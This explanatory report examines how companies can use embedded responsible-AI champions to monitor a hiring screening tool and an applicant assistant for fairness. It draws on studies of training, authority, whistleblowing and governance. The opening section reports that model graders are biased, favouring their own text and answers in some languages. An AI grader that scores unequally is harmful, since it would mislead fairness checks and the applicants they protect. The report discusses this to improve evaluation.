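Model graders have biases of their own. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the order of two answers can affect which one wins, and graders tend to favour their own text. *BiasScope* (2026) also lists social biases, such as giving different scores because of a name or favouring Western values. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines graders that favour some languages over others. If the assistant helps applicants equally well in English and Spanish but the grader gives Spanish answers lower scores, the champion will report a gap that doesn't exist.

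When Eloundou and colleagues told their grader, GPT-4o, which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups from the grader, and they had it grade every pair of answers twice, in both orders. They then compared the grader with human raters on small samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 0.69 for Hispanic names, so it may be worth trying more than one grader.

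*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that two people's ratings of bias differed about as much as a person's and a model's ratings did. But averaging several people's ratings partly cancels out their errors if they err in different directions, while a single model can repeat the same error across a million answers.

The champion can therefore use a model to grade most of the answers and compare its grades with human grades on a hundred or so, separately for each group. She can choose examples that matter for the product, such as advice about career breaks. She shouldn't be the only human grader, since she may not notice what an applicant from another background would find insulting.

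### Sampling real conversations

Simulated users, like invented prompts, can miss what real users do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared language models playing customers with real people and found the simulated customers unreliable. Among the real American participants, the AI agent being tested succeeded less often with speakers of African American English than with speakers of standard English. The difference was nearly 12 percentage points for people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points for those aged 55 and over. A team that tested only with younger adults could have missed most of this difference.

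Paired prompts are also awkward for long conversations. Once two answers differ, a real user might reply differently to each, so Eloundou and colleagues tested only the first message.

The alternative is to read a random sample of real conversations and mark whether each user got what they needed. If the assistant succeeds with 70% of one group and 58% of another, 100 conversations from each group would be too few to rule out chance, but 200 from each would be enough.

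A champion who reads conversations can recognise failures that an automatic score would miss. For example, the score would count an applicant as satisfied if they replied "ok thanks" to a wrong answer about deadlines. But the champion needs permission to read private conversations, and usually won't know which group each user belongs to. The team could instead pay volunteers to use the assistant and ask them which group they belong to.

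### Complaints

Complaints have the opposite weakness, because they come only from users who choose to complain. Suppose the assistant fails 5% of 10,000 users in group A, and one in ten of those complains. It also fails 10% of 1,000 users in group B, but only one in 25 of those complains, perhaps because the complaints form is in English. The company receives 50 complaints from group A (5 per 1,000 users) and 4 from group B (4 per 1,000 users). Group B appears slightly better served, although the assistant fails its members twice as often.

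So complaints can help the team discover what to measure, though they are a poor way to measure a gap. The team writes a short list of categories, such as "misunderstood what I wrote" or "assumed something about me", and assigns each complaint to one or more of them. As with the reviewed applications, two people should code some of the same complaints. If many complaints fit no category, the team needs to change the list.

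A champion can notice a common cause behind complaints that a dashboard counts in separate categories. Suppose one applicant writes that the assistant ignored her diploma, another that it told him to finish school, and a third that it kept asking for his grades. The team might file these under three different headings. The champion knows that all three applicants trained abroad and that the team recently changed how the assistant reads qualifications. She can then write paired prompts that differ only in where the applicant studied, and find out whether the problem affects more than three people. To do this, she needs the support staff to send her what the applicants wrote, because a monthly total would not include these details.

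## What champions need to learn and how they are taught

A champion who connects three complaints about foreign diplomas, and then writes paired prompts to test her hunch, is using several skills, and few people start with all of them. Microsoft picked enthusiasts as its champions, so they presumably had to learn many of these skills afterwards.

### The skills behind the monitoring

To carry out the monitoring schedule for the screening tool, a champion needs five skills:

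| Skill | What she does with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a measure | Decides whether to compare everyone the tool recommends or only the qualified people | She reports a number that hides the gap |
| Reading an interval | Sees that a gap measured on 50 people could be chance | She sends engineers after noise, or declares the tool fair too early |
| Knowing the users | Suspects that the tool mishandles foreign qualifications | She checks only sex and ethnicity |
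| Documenting a finding | Records the data, dates, groups and doubts | Nobody can repeat the check after she leaves |
| Explaining a finding | Tells engineers where to look and the product manager what to decide | Nobody acts on it |

A champion doesn't have to derive formulas, since software can calculate an interval, but she has to interpret the result. She also has to record the comparisons in which she found nothing. If she made 20 comparisons and wrote up only the alarming one, a reader could easily mistake a false alarm for a real finding.

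Employers' lists of skills are much longer. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations: technical researcher, researcher in law or social science, data scientist, engineer, policy analyst, manager and director. All seven are dedicated jobs, so the list describes embedded specialists and central staff, not champions.

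A champion's monitoring work overlaps with two of these occupations. Data scientists test models for fairness and explain the results to technical and non-technical colleagues, while engineers build the tools for monitoring bias. Advertisements for data scientists asked for advanced analysis and programming, and some understanding of sociology and AI regulation. Most advertisements for engineers put little emphasis on communication. A champion needs a small part of each job's skills, plus close knowledge of one product's users, which neither job description mentions.

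Using the catalogue as an entry requirement would be a mistake. Job advertisements show what employers hope for, and the two most relevant descriptions are based only on advertisements, because none of the 14 interviewees was a data scientist or an engineer. The people Rismani and Moon interviewed had often specialised in only one or two disciplines. They described themselves as translators, because a word like "fairness" means different things to a statistician and a lawyer. A champion with a full-time job can't become an expert in both fields, but she can learn to notice when two colleagues are using the same word differently.

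### What goes wrong without them

The clearest examples are a few years old. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave 11 industry practitioners data on about 650 Portuguese school pupils and asked them to build a model that would help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. All 11 had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit, which is free software that calculates fairness measures and offers corrections.

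Nine of them treated the pupils' sex as sensitive information. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information, and none of the seven asked whether other data might stand in for it. If the screening team made this mistake, the model would still have data on gaps in applicants' employment, and could go on marking down women who had taken time off to care for children. If the team deleted applicants' sex from its records as well as from the model's inputs, the champion could no longer monitor fairness by comparing men with women.

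Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five switched to predicting a category after learning that the toolkits handled categories better. Most participants copied example code, and only one tried to work out what the choice of measure implied. They had only about half an hour with the toolkits, which may explain some of the copying, though several expected to be just as rushed at work.

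In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) watched 30 practitioners plan models that predict which patients will return to hospital. Twelve of them applied every fairness measure in the toolkit without considering what the measures meant. They then declared the model satisfactory if certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached a certain value. Six of the ten newcomers to fairness did this, compared with two of the eleven most experienced people. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues describes the practitioners as trying to justify the model, but the original study reports arbitrary choices, not deliberate ones.

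Arbitrary choices can do plenty of damage. Here are five measures for the screening tool, all calculated from the same six-month figures for sales assistant jobs:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone recommended | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| Qualified people recommended | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Unqualified people recommended | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Recommended people who are qualified | 72.7% | 70% | 2.7 points |
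| Applicants the tool judged correctly | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

Someone who called the tool fair because most gaps were below 5 points would miss the 10-point gap, which matters most to a qualified applicant. Checking only one row, chosen at random, would also miss it four times out of five.

In the same study, Balayn and colleagues asked participants about the limits of fairness measures and corrections, and only 20% mentioned that the data a model receives might change. People who don't expect such changes have little reason to check a model's fairness again after launch.

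Toolkits were unfamiliar to many people at the time. The 2026 review finds that practitioners now often use them in their daily work and adapt them to their products. It also finds that fairness testing has become a habit for some developers, especially where employers support learning. But studies from 2023 to 2025 still describe people misreading their tools' results, and one from 2025 found that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't understand how the measures differ. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people with responsible AI tasks often lack the expertise for them.

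Generative AI has added to the problem. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners struggled to say what a fair output would be, and in which user researchers and policy staff found the new systems harder to understand than older ones. The review counts papers rather than people, so it can't show how common misuse is today. The newest papers it covers are from August 2025.

### How people learn at work

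*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had created training for practitioners. Most had learned about responsible AI at work, and many had taught themselves from research papers, books, online courses and social media. The material they found depended on whom they followed and which words they searched for. One educator's company seemed to have called the subject "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" at different times, so a newcomer might not know which term to search for.

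People also learned from colleagues, in team chats, reading groups and, in one case, a community of practice, where people who do similar work across a company share what they know. Many of the teachers were practitioners still learning themselves. One recalled that "everybody just started turning to me". Some champions probably start this way. A self-taught champion who wrongly believes that deleting a data field removes bias may teach this to the whole team.

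#### What company courses contain

The company courses described in these interviews mostly taught calculation or procedure, such as how to compare a model's performance across groups, use a toolkit or get through the company's review. Educators preferred live teaching in small groups, particularly for questions with no single right answer, but their employers wanted courses that many people could take alone. One educator had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour. Another spoke of reducing the material to a five-minute video.

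Madaio and colleagues kept the companies anonymous and did not analyse the courses, partly because they lacked access to some of them, so these examples give only a partial picture. IBM trains its focal points in AI ethics. Microsoft's online course on AI governance sets out the champion's five duties, but a person can know these and still be unable to measure a fairness gap.

Courses also tend to test what is easiest to mark. An educator can check whether a student correctly calculated the true positive rate for each group, but has no answer key for whether the student should have used that measure. A course may therefore test calculations that software could do and leave students' judgement untested. Some educators fell back on testimonials from former students.

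Speaking up is even harder to teach. Educators struggled to show learners how to take a concern to their manager, and learners wanted help justifying the work to people who control the budget. Champions who can calculate an interval but can't explain to a busy product manager why it matters need similar help.

#### Awareness and practice

In an awareness course, staff learn that the company has AI principles and why they matter. This may not achieve much. One educator told Madaio and colleagues about employees who said they knew their company had AI principles but couldn't name one.

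Working with the team's own data exposes champions to problems that a course designer would normally remove. A generic exercise might include a column for each applicant's sex, but the team's data may not, and colleagues may disagree about who counts as qualified. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) similarly argues that a fairness checklist meant to suit every product can be too general for any particular team to use.

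Good materials don't guarantee that anyone will use them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings at an organisation whose governance staff had prepared templates, workflows and training modules. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a template. Another team completed its templates afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers could not see what happened outside the meetings, but the findings fit what practitioners elsewhere have described.

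#### Mentors and peers

Madaio and colleagues suggest that companies set up mentoring programmes and support communities of practice. They did not test the effect of either, but Balayn and colleagues offer some indirect support. Ten of their participants had learned about fairness largely through contact with researchers or with teams from several disciplines, and all ten chose fairness measures to suit the case. Of the participants who had learned mainly from code, half looked at every measure without thinking about what it meant.

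The comparison is suggestive, but people who seek out researchers may be more critical to begin with. Mentors can also pass on their own blind spots. Still, they have a practical advantage over videos because they can ask "why that measure?" when the champion picks it. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 educators in industry and found a significant gap between the ways people learn from one another and the training that companies currently provide.

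### What studies of training have measured

There is far more evidence that people lack training than evidence about which training works. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments.

The study by Balayn and colleagues included a small before-and-after comparison. In about two hours, the ten newcomers worked on a medical prediction task, took a tutorial on a fairness toolkit and worked on a second task. They did not naturally think about fairness during the first task, but during the second they discussed whom the model might treat unfairly, weighed measures against one another and considered corrections.

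Six of these same ten people took the toolkit at face value, so a short tutorial can get people to measure fairness without teaching them how to choose a measure. We also can't give the tutorial all the credit, because there was no comparison group and the interviewer had been asking about harms throughout. Some participants said the conversation had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had.

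Nahar and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a different method, showing people stories. They advertised it as a study of how to evaluate machine learning in general, because people with no interest in responsible AI were unlikely to volunteer for a study about it. Of the 29 practitioners they recruited, five were still committed advocates of responsible AI.

Each person first listed, without help, the harms their own project might do. They then read two AI-written stories about their project and considered a second kind of harm. Some people, chosen at random, got plain stories, and the others got vivid and surprising ones. In one of the researchers' vivid examples, a maintenance system detects that hardly anyone uses an office's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

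| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on the second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm in the second task, on average | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The difference is large, and the two sets of stories were about the same length, so reading time doesn't explain it. One person who worked on code generation had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to the field, but later conceded that a model could favour code written by English speakers.

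But a longer list of harms is not necessarily better, and people may take longer because they are confused. The participants were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more careful than they would be at their desks. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of them and got nine replies. Six of the nine had read vivid stories, and they described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection. Nine replies are too few for a comparison, and people who had changed something may have been more willing to reply.

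This trial is most useful to a champion for learning how to teach colleagues, since most of the participants were the kind of people she has to persuade. It doesn't show how to train the champion herself. Neither study measured whether any product became fairer afterwards.

### A sample curriculum for the screening team

The curriculum below is an untested illustration, and its hours are guesses. It takes about 25 hours, far longer than the sessions in either study, because most of it is practice on the team's own product.

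| Step | Hours | What the champion does |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 | Sits with a recruiter, reads 30 applications that the tool rejected, and lists the groups it might fail and why |
| Measures | 3 | Writes down which measure matters most for this product, then calculates all five for the past six months |
| Chance | 3 | Runs the usual 20 comparisons on invented data from a perfectly fair tool, several times over, and counts the false alarms |
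| Causes | 4 | Uses the team's log of changes to explain a past shift in recommendation rates |
| Explaining | 3 | Writes a one-page finding and presents it to an engineer, then to a product manager who wants to launch anyway |
| Supervised review | 8 | Organises a six-monthly review of applications alongside an experienced analyst |

The step on users comes first because the champion can't choose a sensible measure until she knows how a mistake affects an applicant. She must then commit to a measure before she sees the results, so that she can't pick the one with the best result. The step on chance may be the most memorable, because she will know that every alarm is false. If she will also monitor the assistant that answers applicants' questions, she will need another session on paired prompts and on checking a model's grades against human ones.

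Before the team relies on a champion's figures, she should pass a test with two files of old applications. In the first, an engineer has blanked the overseas qualifications field in all applications from a certain date onward and rerun the tool. The selection-rate ratio stays above 0.8, but the tool now recommends noticeably fewer of the qualified people in group B. She has to find the gap, give its uncertainty interval, and trace it to the blanked field and the date the change began.

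Nothing is wrong in the second file, but one month looks bad. That month, the tool recommended 365 of 830 people from group A (44%) and 29 of 83 from group B (35%), a ratio of 0.79. The interval around the 9-point difference runs from about −2 to 20 points. She should say that a fair tool will occasionally produce a month like this, that the month doesn't prove that the tool is fair either, and that she would keep monitoring it.

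Someone guessing "fault" or "no fault" would get both files right one time in four, so the champion must also write half a page on each file for an engineer and a product manager who don't know the answers. She doesn't pass if they can't tell from it what they should do next.

A champion who fails the test can still advise her colleagues and escalate their concerns, but an analyst should check her figures until she passes. Passing shows that she can find a fault that somebody thought to plant, so the team should prepare new test files every year, based on whatever has gone wrong since the last test.

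## Time, authority and independence: acting on what is found

Passing a test on old files shows that a champion can find a gap, but applicants are no better off until somebody changes the tool. Suppose her six-monthly review of sales assistant jobs shows the 10-point gap between qualified people in groups A and B from the earlier example. Several people now have unplanned work to do.

| Step | Who has to act | How it can stall |
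|---|---|---|
| Confirm the gap on a fresh sample | Recruiters, for about 125 hours | The first review used up all of group B's applications, so they need another shop's applicants or months of new ones |
| Trace the cause to the redesigned application form | The champion and an engineer | Her manager wants her back on her main job |
| Decide whether the gap is big enough to fix | The product manager | Nobody agreed beforehand how big is too big |
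| Schedule the fix | The product manager and the engineers | A feature for a large customer comes first |
| Escalate, if the fix doesn't happen | The champion | She fears for her career, or the person she would tell has changed jobs |
| Release the fix and measure again | The engineers and the champion | Everyone has moved on to something else |

If the tool recommended qualified people in group B at the same rate as those in group A, about three more of them would be recommended each month. Delaying the fix by a quarter therefore means that about ten qualified people miss a recommendation in this one type of job without knowing they have reason to complain.

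A fairness concern can easily go unaddressed without anyone refusing to act. The product manager agrees that the gap looks worrying and schedules the fix for next quarter. When next quarter comes, a large customer wants something else, and the team works on that instead. The champion never gets a refusal that she could escalate.

### Time

A promise of protected time may not last long. In *‘When everyone’s responsible, no one is’*, Dina (2026) recounts a story told by a guest at a retreat held by the automation company Zapier. During an earlier attempt to spread automation through a company, the leaders agreed to protect 20% of a champion's time, but the champion's manager took it back within a month because there was more work to do.

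A champion allotted 20% of a 40-hour week has about 35 hours a month for the role. The sample curriculum for the screening team takes 25 hours. If she lost her allotted time after a month, she would have finished her training and had about ten hours to apply it.

Zapier's director of AI transformation, Philip Lakin, told the guests that the leaders in this story had never really backed the idea. Zapier sets aside, in writing, 30% to 40% of the job for the people who lead AI projects in each line of business, and removes that share of their other duties. Removing those duties probably matters more than the percentage, since an extra 20% on top of a full-time job is overtime.

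These people all had the job of getting colleagues to use AI or automation, and none had a fairness role. A manager may be more willing to give up an employee's time for work that is expected to save the team effort than for work that mostly brings bad news. The lost 20% is one person's recollection, and Zapier, which paid for Dina's flights, lodging and meals, was describing its own arrangement. Zapier's account is weak evidence that the arrangement works, but it shows what a serious commitment would look like.

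Deng and colleagues found many studies in which people had to fit fairness evaluations into product teams' schedules, so they managed only superficial checks. Many kept the work going by doing more than their formal roles required, which the studies often report as a cause of burnout. Startups had even less room for fairness work than large companies.

The load may also be growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month, and by April 2026 they had nearly done so. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check. Within months of the request, automated tools were reviewing more of the changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes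 without comment.

Most code changes don't affect whom a screening tool recommends, so a champion's work would not necessarily double too. But if she spends two hours comparing recommendation rates before and after each change that might matter, six such changes a month would take 12 of her 35 hours, and twelve would take 24. AI could run the comparisons, but someone would still have to work out what each alarm meant.

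Developers at the company undid about the same proportion of changes as before. That is reassuring about faults that engineers notice, but they would not undo a change because of a fairness gap that nobody had measured. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. A champion who relies on colleagues to mention changes may hear less if fewer of them wrote or read the code.

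### Authority

Suppose the champion keeps her hours, confirms the gap and traces it to the form. She still can't make anyone fix it.

The most detailed account of this problem comes from Ahlawat and colleagues, who in 2023 interviewed 26 US-based people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Twenty-one were full-time employees and the rest were contractors or volunteers. Many belonged to separate ethics teams that had no product of their own. The interviewees resembled embedded specialists or central staff more than champions.

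Participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Ahlawat and colleagues explain that measuring a problem doesn't interfere with the product team's goals, whereas fixing it might delay a launch or remove a feature. When the researchers asked what product teams had decided, many participants admitted they didn't really know.

One ethics team got a fairness measure built into its company's platform for A/B tests, in which engineers give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. Engineers could then see a change's effects on fairness and on the business side by side. But a participant said that getting the measure included was one thing and "having people take action on it is another".

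This is a serious problem for the case for champions, because most of a champion's work after launch would be measurement. A company could name a champion in every team and receive a well-calculated fairness gap from each every six months without changing anything.

#### What gave ethics staff more influence

Formal release procedures helped, but they had limits. At companies that required a review before launch, ethics staff had more power in negotiations, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had reported only its best results. Yet an applied scientist at one of these companies, who had joined a major launch with three months to go, summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

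When product teams did act, they often chose the quickest remedy. One company blocked a list of words before a public demonstration, which broke other systems. The screening team might similarly add a few points to the score of everyone in group B. That would close the measured gap but leave the form broken, and it could count as intentional discrimination in the United States.

The interviewees had the most success when they could present an ethical problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis. One said that a lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Another, a manager who worked on fairness, said that when there was no legal risk and a fix would badly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

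The champion's best argument is probably that the product is flawed. The tool misses good applicants who trained abroad, and the shops that pay for it would presumably like to hire them. But only one in eleven qualified applicants belongs to group B, and Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to justify work that would help a small share of users. The legal argument is weaker because the selection-rate ratio of 0.91 passes the four-fifths rule, though a lawyer might still worry about private lawsuits.

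#### Whether champions should have more power

Several interviewees did not want the final say. They saw their job as giving product teams accurate information, and thought product managers should make the trade-offs. They have a point, because a product manager has to consider cost and usefulness as well as fairness, and a champion who thought only about gaps might block an update that would help everyone. But this arrangement works only if the product manager has some reason to care about the gap, and if somebody will notice when the product manager always decides to wait.

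Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people who work on ethics, and the product teams might remember the same disputes differently. Champions also have an advantage over most of these interviewees because they help to build the product. A champion who is a data scientist and maintains the code that reads application forms may be able to change it in an afternoon so that the tool treats a blank field as unknown rather than as no qualification. She would still need a colleague to approve the change, but she wouldn't have to persuade another team to find time for it. She would not have this advantage with larger fixes, such as collecting new training data.

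### What it costs to speak up

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on responsible AI. Most found their colleagues agreeable, but problems came from how the companies organised and rewarded work.

Launches took priority. Ethics staff had the best results when teams consulted them early enough to change direction, but teams often came to them after training the model and just before the deadline. One interviewee described the usual response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

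Companies also judged teams by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and most ethical concerns had no metric. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to find evidence that doing nothing would lose more money than acting, but never saw anyone find it. Even when ethics staff offered numbers through fairness toolkits, engineers wanted to know what score counted as passing ("What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often nobody could tell them.

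Reorganisations undid much of the rest. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had so little formal power that they depended on personal relationships, and each reorganisation broke some of these. A champion's new manager might never have agreed to her spending 20% of her time on the role, and a reorganisation higher up might remove the person she was supposed to escalate problems to.

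Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to spot a problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower with no protection. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups. A woman of colour said that the people most invested in the work had often experienced discrimination themselves, so they felt they had to speak up. She had met hostile responses and felt unable to shut them down. Many also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

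#### Who speaks, and who gets a hearing

Interviews like these can show that the risk is real to the people who face it, but not how common it is. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey of 217 people who work in software of all kinds, suggests a different pattern. Among those who had seen ethical issues in their employer's products, women were more likely than men to say that they raised such issues with senior colleagues and that their opinions counted. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their feedback had influenced the product.

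This doesn't refute what Ali and colleagues heard. More than half the sample came from two groups, white men from richer countries (62 people) and Black women from poorer ones (61), so the survey can't separate the effects of race, gender and region. The survey also covered whether people spoke up and whether anyone listened, but not what happened to their careers, even though someone who wins an argument about a product can still miss a promotion. Overall, about a quarter of those who had noticed ethical issues said they could rarely or never intervene.

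Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, looked more closely at what keeps people quiet. They had three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game about how AI products might go wrong, then asked nearly all of them how the game differed from their usual discussions. Several found it easier to talk when their boss wasn't there. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now objected only to the things she felt most strongly about. Some engineers dismissed concerns as edge cases, and a busy engineer might well dismiss a concern about foreign qualifications in the same way. One team played with its manager and said that nobody held back, though reviewing ethical issues was that team's job.

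The study is small, and its authors warn against generalising from it, but it is relevant to choosing champions. Microsoft's staff wrote that commitment mattered more than seniority in a champion. That may be true for teaching colleagues, but a junior champion will find it harder to tell an engineer with twenty years' experience that the tool is unfair. If a company mostly appoints junior people who care about fairness because they have experienced discrimination, the riskiest part of the job, challenging senior colleagues, falls to the people with the least protection.

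### Whether a champion can be independent

The manager decides how much time the champion gets for fairness work and has a say in her pay and promotion. The manager also probably wants to release on time, because promotions depend on shipping, as an interviewee told Smith and colleagues. A financial auditor in the champion's position would have a conflict of interest.

Even if her manager never threatens her, a champion may want to avoid trouble, and she has many respectable ways to make a gap look smaller. She can report the 4-point difference in overall recommendation rates and leave out the 10-point difference among qualified people. She can say that the interval is wide and keep asking for more samples. She can suggest a stricter definition of "qualified" that happens to exclude people with foreign diplomas. Each choice is sometimes correct, so readers of her report can't easily tell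 whether she acted out of caution or fear, and she may not know herself.

Managers close to a product can also be too sure of it. When Ali and colleagues asked a director at a large technology company about fairness problems that arise close to launch, the director replied that such issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

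Outsiders given the job instead often can't see enough of the product. Product teams had little reason to explain their systems to the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. One team would not give ethics staff access to the version customers used, so they had to write their own software to collect its output. Some teams kept their release dates secret. An outside reviewer of the screening tool might find the 10-point gap but would probably take much longer to connect it to a form that a customer redesigned in February.

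Nor does independence get problems fixed. Ethics teams with no product to launch had less reason than a champion to play down what they found, and product teams still overruled them. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. (This means that most auditors had met the problem at least once, not that companies ignored 80% of their advice.)

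The champion should keep doing the measuring, because she has the access and the knowledge, but without the choices that would tempt her. The team can settle the measure, the sample size and the definition of "qualified" before anyone sees the data, and someone outside the team, such as an analyst in a central office, can recalculate her figures. No rule can remove her discretion over which new problems to look for.

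### Remedies

Controlled experiments are rare in this field, and nearly all the evidence below consists of people describing what they lacked.

| Remedy | What it would change for this alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written hours, with other duties removed | The champion has time to trace the form | Many reports that lack of time stops the work; one company's account of the remedy |
| A second reporting line | Someone outside the team hears her concerns and contributes to her performance review | Indirect and mixed: separate ethics teams had more distance from product teams but little power over them |
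| Thresholds agreed in advance | Nobody can decide that 10 points is acceptable after seeing the result | Engineers ask for them; Ahlawat and colleagues recommend tracking them; no test of their effect |
| The right to pause a release | A confirmed gap holds up other work until someone decides | Ethics staff report more bargaining power where releases need approval |
| Protection for those who escalate | She can go over the product manager's head | Good evidence that people fear the consequences; none here that a particular protection works |

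Hours set aside in writing for the champion's role are the easiest to check, since her manager has either removed some of her other work or not. But they only help with the first steps of raising an alarm. A second reporting line addresses the conflict of interest more directly, provided the second manager doesn't also gain from the launch. This line should be attached to a post rather than a person, or the next reorganisation will remove it.

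#### Thresholds

An agreed threshold takes little effort to set and would deal with the quiet postponement described earlier. The team might write down that if a gap among qualified people exceeds 5 points, and a second sample confirms it, the engineers will start on a fix within two weeks. If the product manager prefers to wait, a more senior manager has to sign a note explaining why. The champion then no longer has to persuade anyone that the gap matters, and the team can't delay a fix without someone taking responsibility for the decision.

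The threshold can become a pass mark, as the four-fifths rule has for some vendors, and a team might then leave a 4-point gap alone for years. As a check, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often an update exceeds the threshold and still gets approved. If the screening team exceeded its threshold eight times in a year and released the update every time, the threshold is having no effect. A champion can keep this count without any authority.

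#### Pausing

The right to pause a release is the strongest of these remedies and needs the most care. The safety lead that helped in the experiment with AI agents had comparable power, but did not risk a promotion by using it, as a human champion might.

A pause also works differently after launch. Holding back the next update puts pressure on the team, but the current version keeps rejecting people, and the next update may contain the fix. To stop the harm, the team would have to switch off the tool's recommendations for sales assistant jobs. The shop's recruiters would then have to read the 3,100 applications that the tool would have rejected over six months. At five minutes each, that is about 10 hours of work a week, which one customer might accept for two weeks.

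False alarms are the other difficulty. With the settings described earlier, the monthly running total would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years for each type of job. If the team monitored five types of job and every alarm triggered a pause, a perfectly fair tool would stop about twice a year, and the champion would soon lose the power to pause it. A better rule would allow a pause only after a second sample has confirmed the gap, and would limit it to two weeks, by which time a senior manager must decide.

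#### Protection

Ali and colleagues call for whistleblower protection for people who do this work. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on the same interviews, argues that government regulation could provide this protection and give company leaders a reason to take the work seriously. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend having a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal routes fail, but it is still unclear how journalists, charities or other outsiders could support this.

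Legal protection may not cover the ordinary case, in which a champion tells a vice president that a colleague keeps postponing a repair, rather than reporting a crime to a regulator. The likely penalty is a lukewarm performance review, which would be very hard to prove was retaliation. A company that wants champions to escalate could have someone other than the product manager assess that part of their work. It could also compare the later promotions of champions who escalated with those of champions who never did. Champions will be making the same comparison themselves, although most companies would have too few champions for it to prove anything.

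## What central governance functions do, and how the work is divided

A central function is a company-wide office, board or team that sets rules for responsible AI, reviews products or supplies shared tools. Its job includes finding out whether escalating concerns harms champions' careers, because that requires promotion records from every product team, which no champion has.

Microsoft's online course on AI governance lists four functions for its Office of Responsible AI: setting company-wide rules and deciding who is responsible for what, helping staff and customers follow those rules, reviewing sensitive uses of AI, and working on public policy. Champions refer cases for review and help people follow the rules, but they can't set rules for other teams or speak for the company. The office reports to the board of directors, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, whereas a champion usually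 reports to someone with a product to release.

### What a champion can't do alone

If two champions report fairness gaps correctly but use different measures, an executive can't compare their products. A central governance function can choose one measure for both. It can also do background work that champions don't have time for. When Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the rules that apply to all its AI products, it reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and involved over 80 employees from more than 30 teams.

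A single standard can be too rigid. For example, a 5-point limit on gaps between qualified applicants can't be applied to an assistant that writes summaries. The new version of Microsoft's standard separates core requirements from those that apply only in particular situations, which should make it less rigid.

Reviewers from a central function can also check a champion's figures without sharing her team's deadline or depending on her manager for promotion.

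Shared tools save work. If a company has 30 product teams and each champion spends 40 hours writing code to calculate gaps and intervals, the total is 1,200 hours, and some of the code will be wrong. A central team could spend 300 hours on one well-tested tool, though any mistake in it would affect all 30 products. Microsoft's *Apply systems for AI governance* recommends considering such tools because checking every system for compliance can be draining.

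It also recommends keeping a central inventory of all the AI models and systems in use, to help set priorities and make audits easier. An inventory can help find faults that no single team could detect. Suppose three products use the same component to read foreign diplomas, and the measured gap in each is 1.5 standard errors. Each falls short of 1.96, so each champion correctly reports that the gap could be chance. A central analyst who knows about the shared component can combine the three:

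> combined result = (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) ÷ √3 = 2.6 standard errors

This is fairly strong evidence of a fault, provided that the three samples are independent and the analyst chose the products because they share the component. If the analyst had instead picked the three products with the largest gaps out of 30, the evidence would look strong even if all the products were fair.

A regulator with questions will usually write to the company rather than to a product team. If teams answered separately, two might describe the same model differently. A central function can give one answer and find out which other products that answer applies to.

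### What a central function does badly

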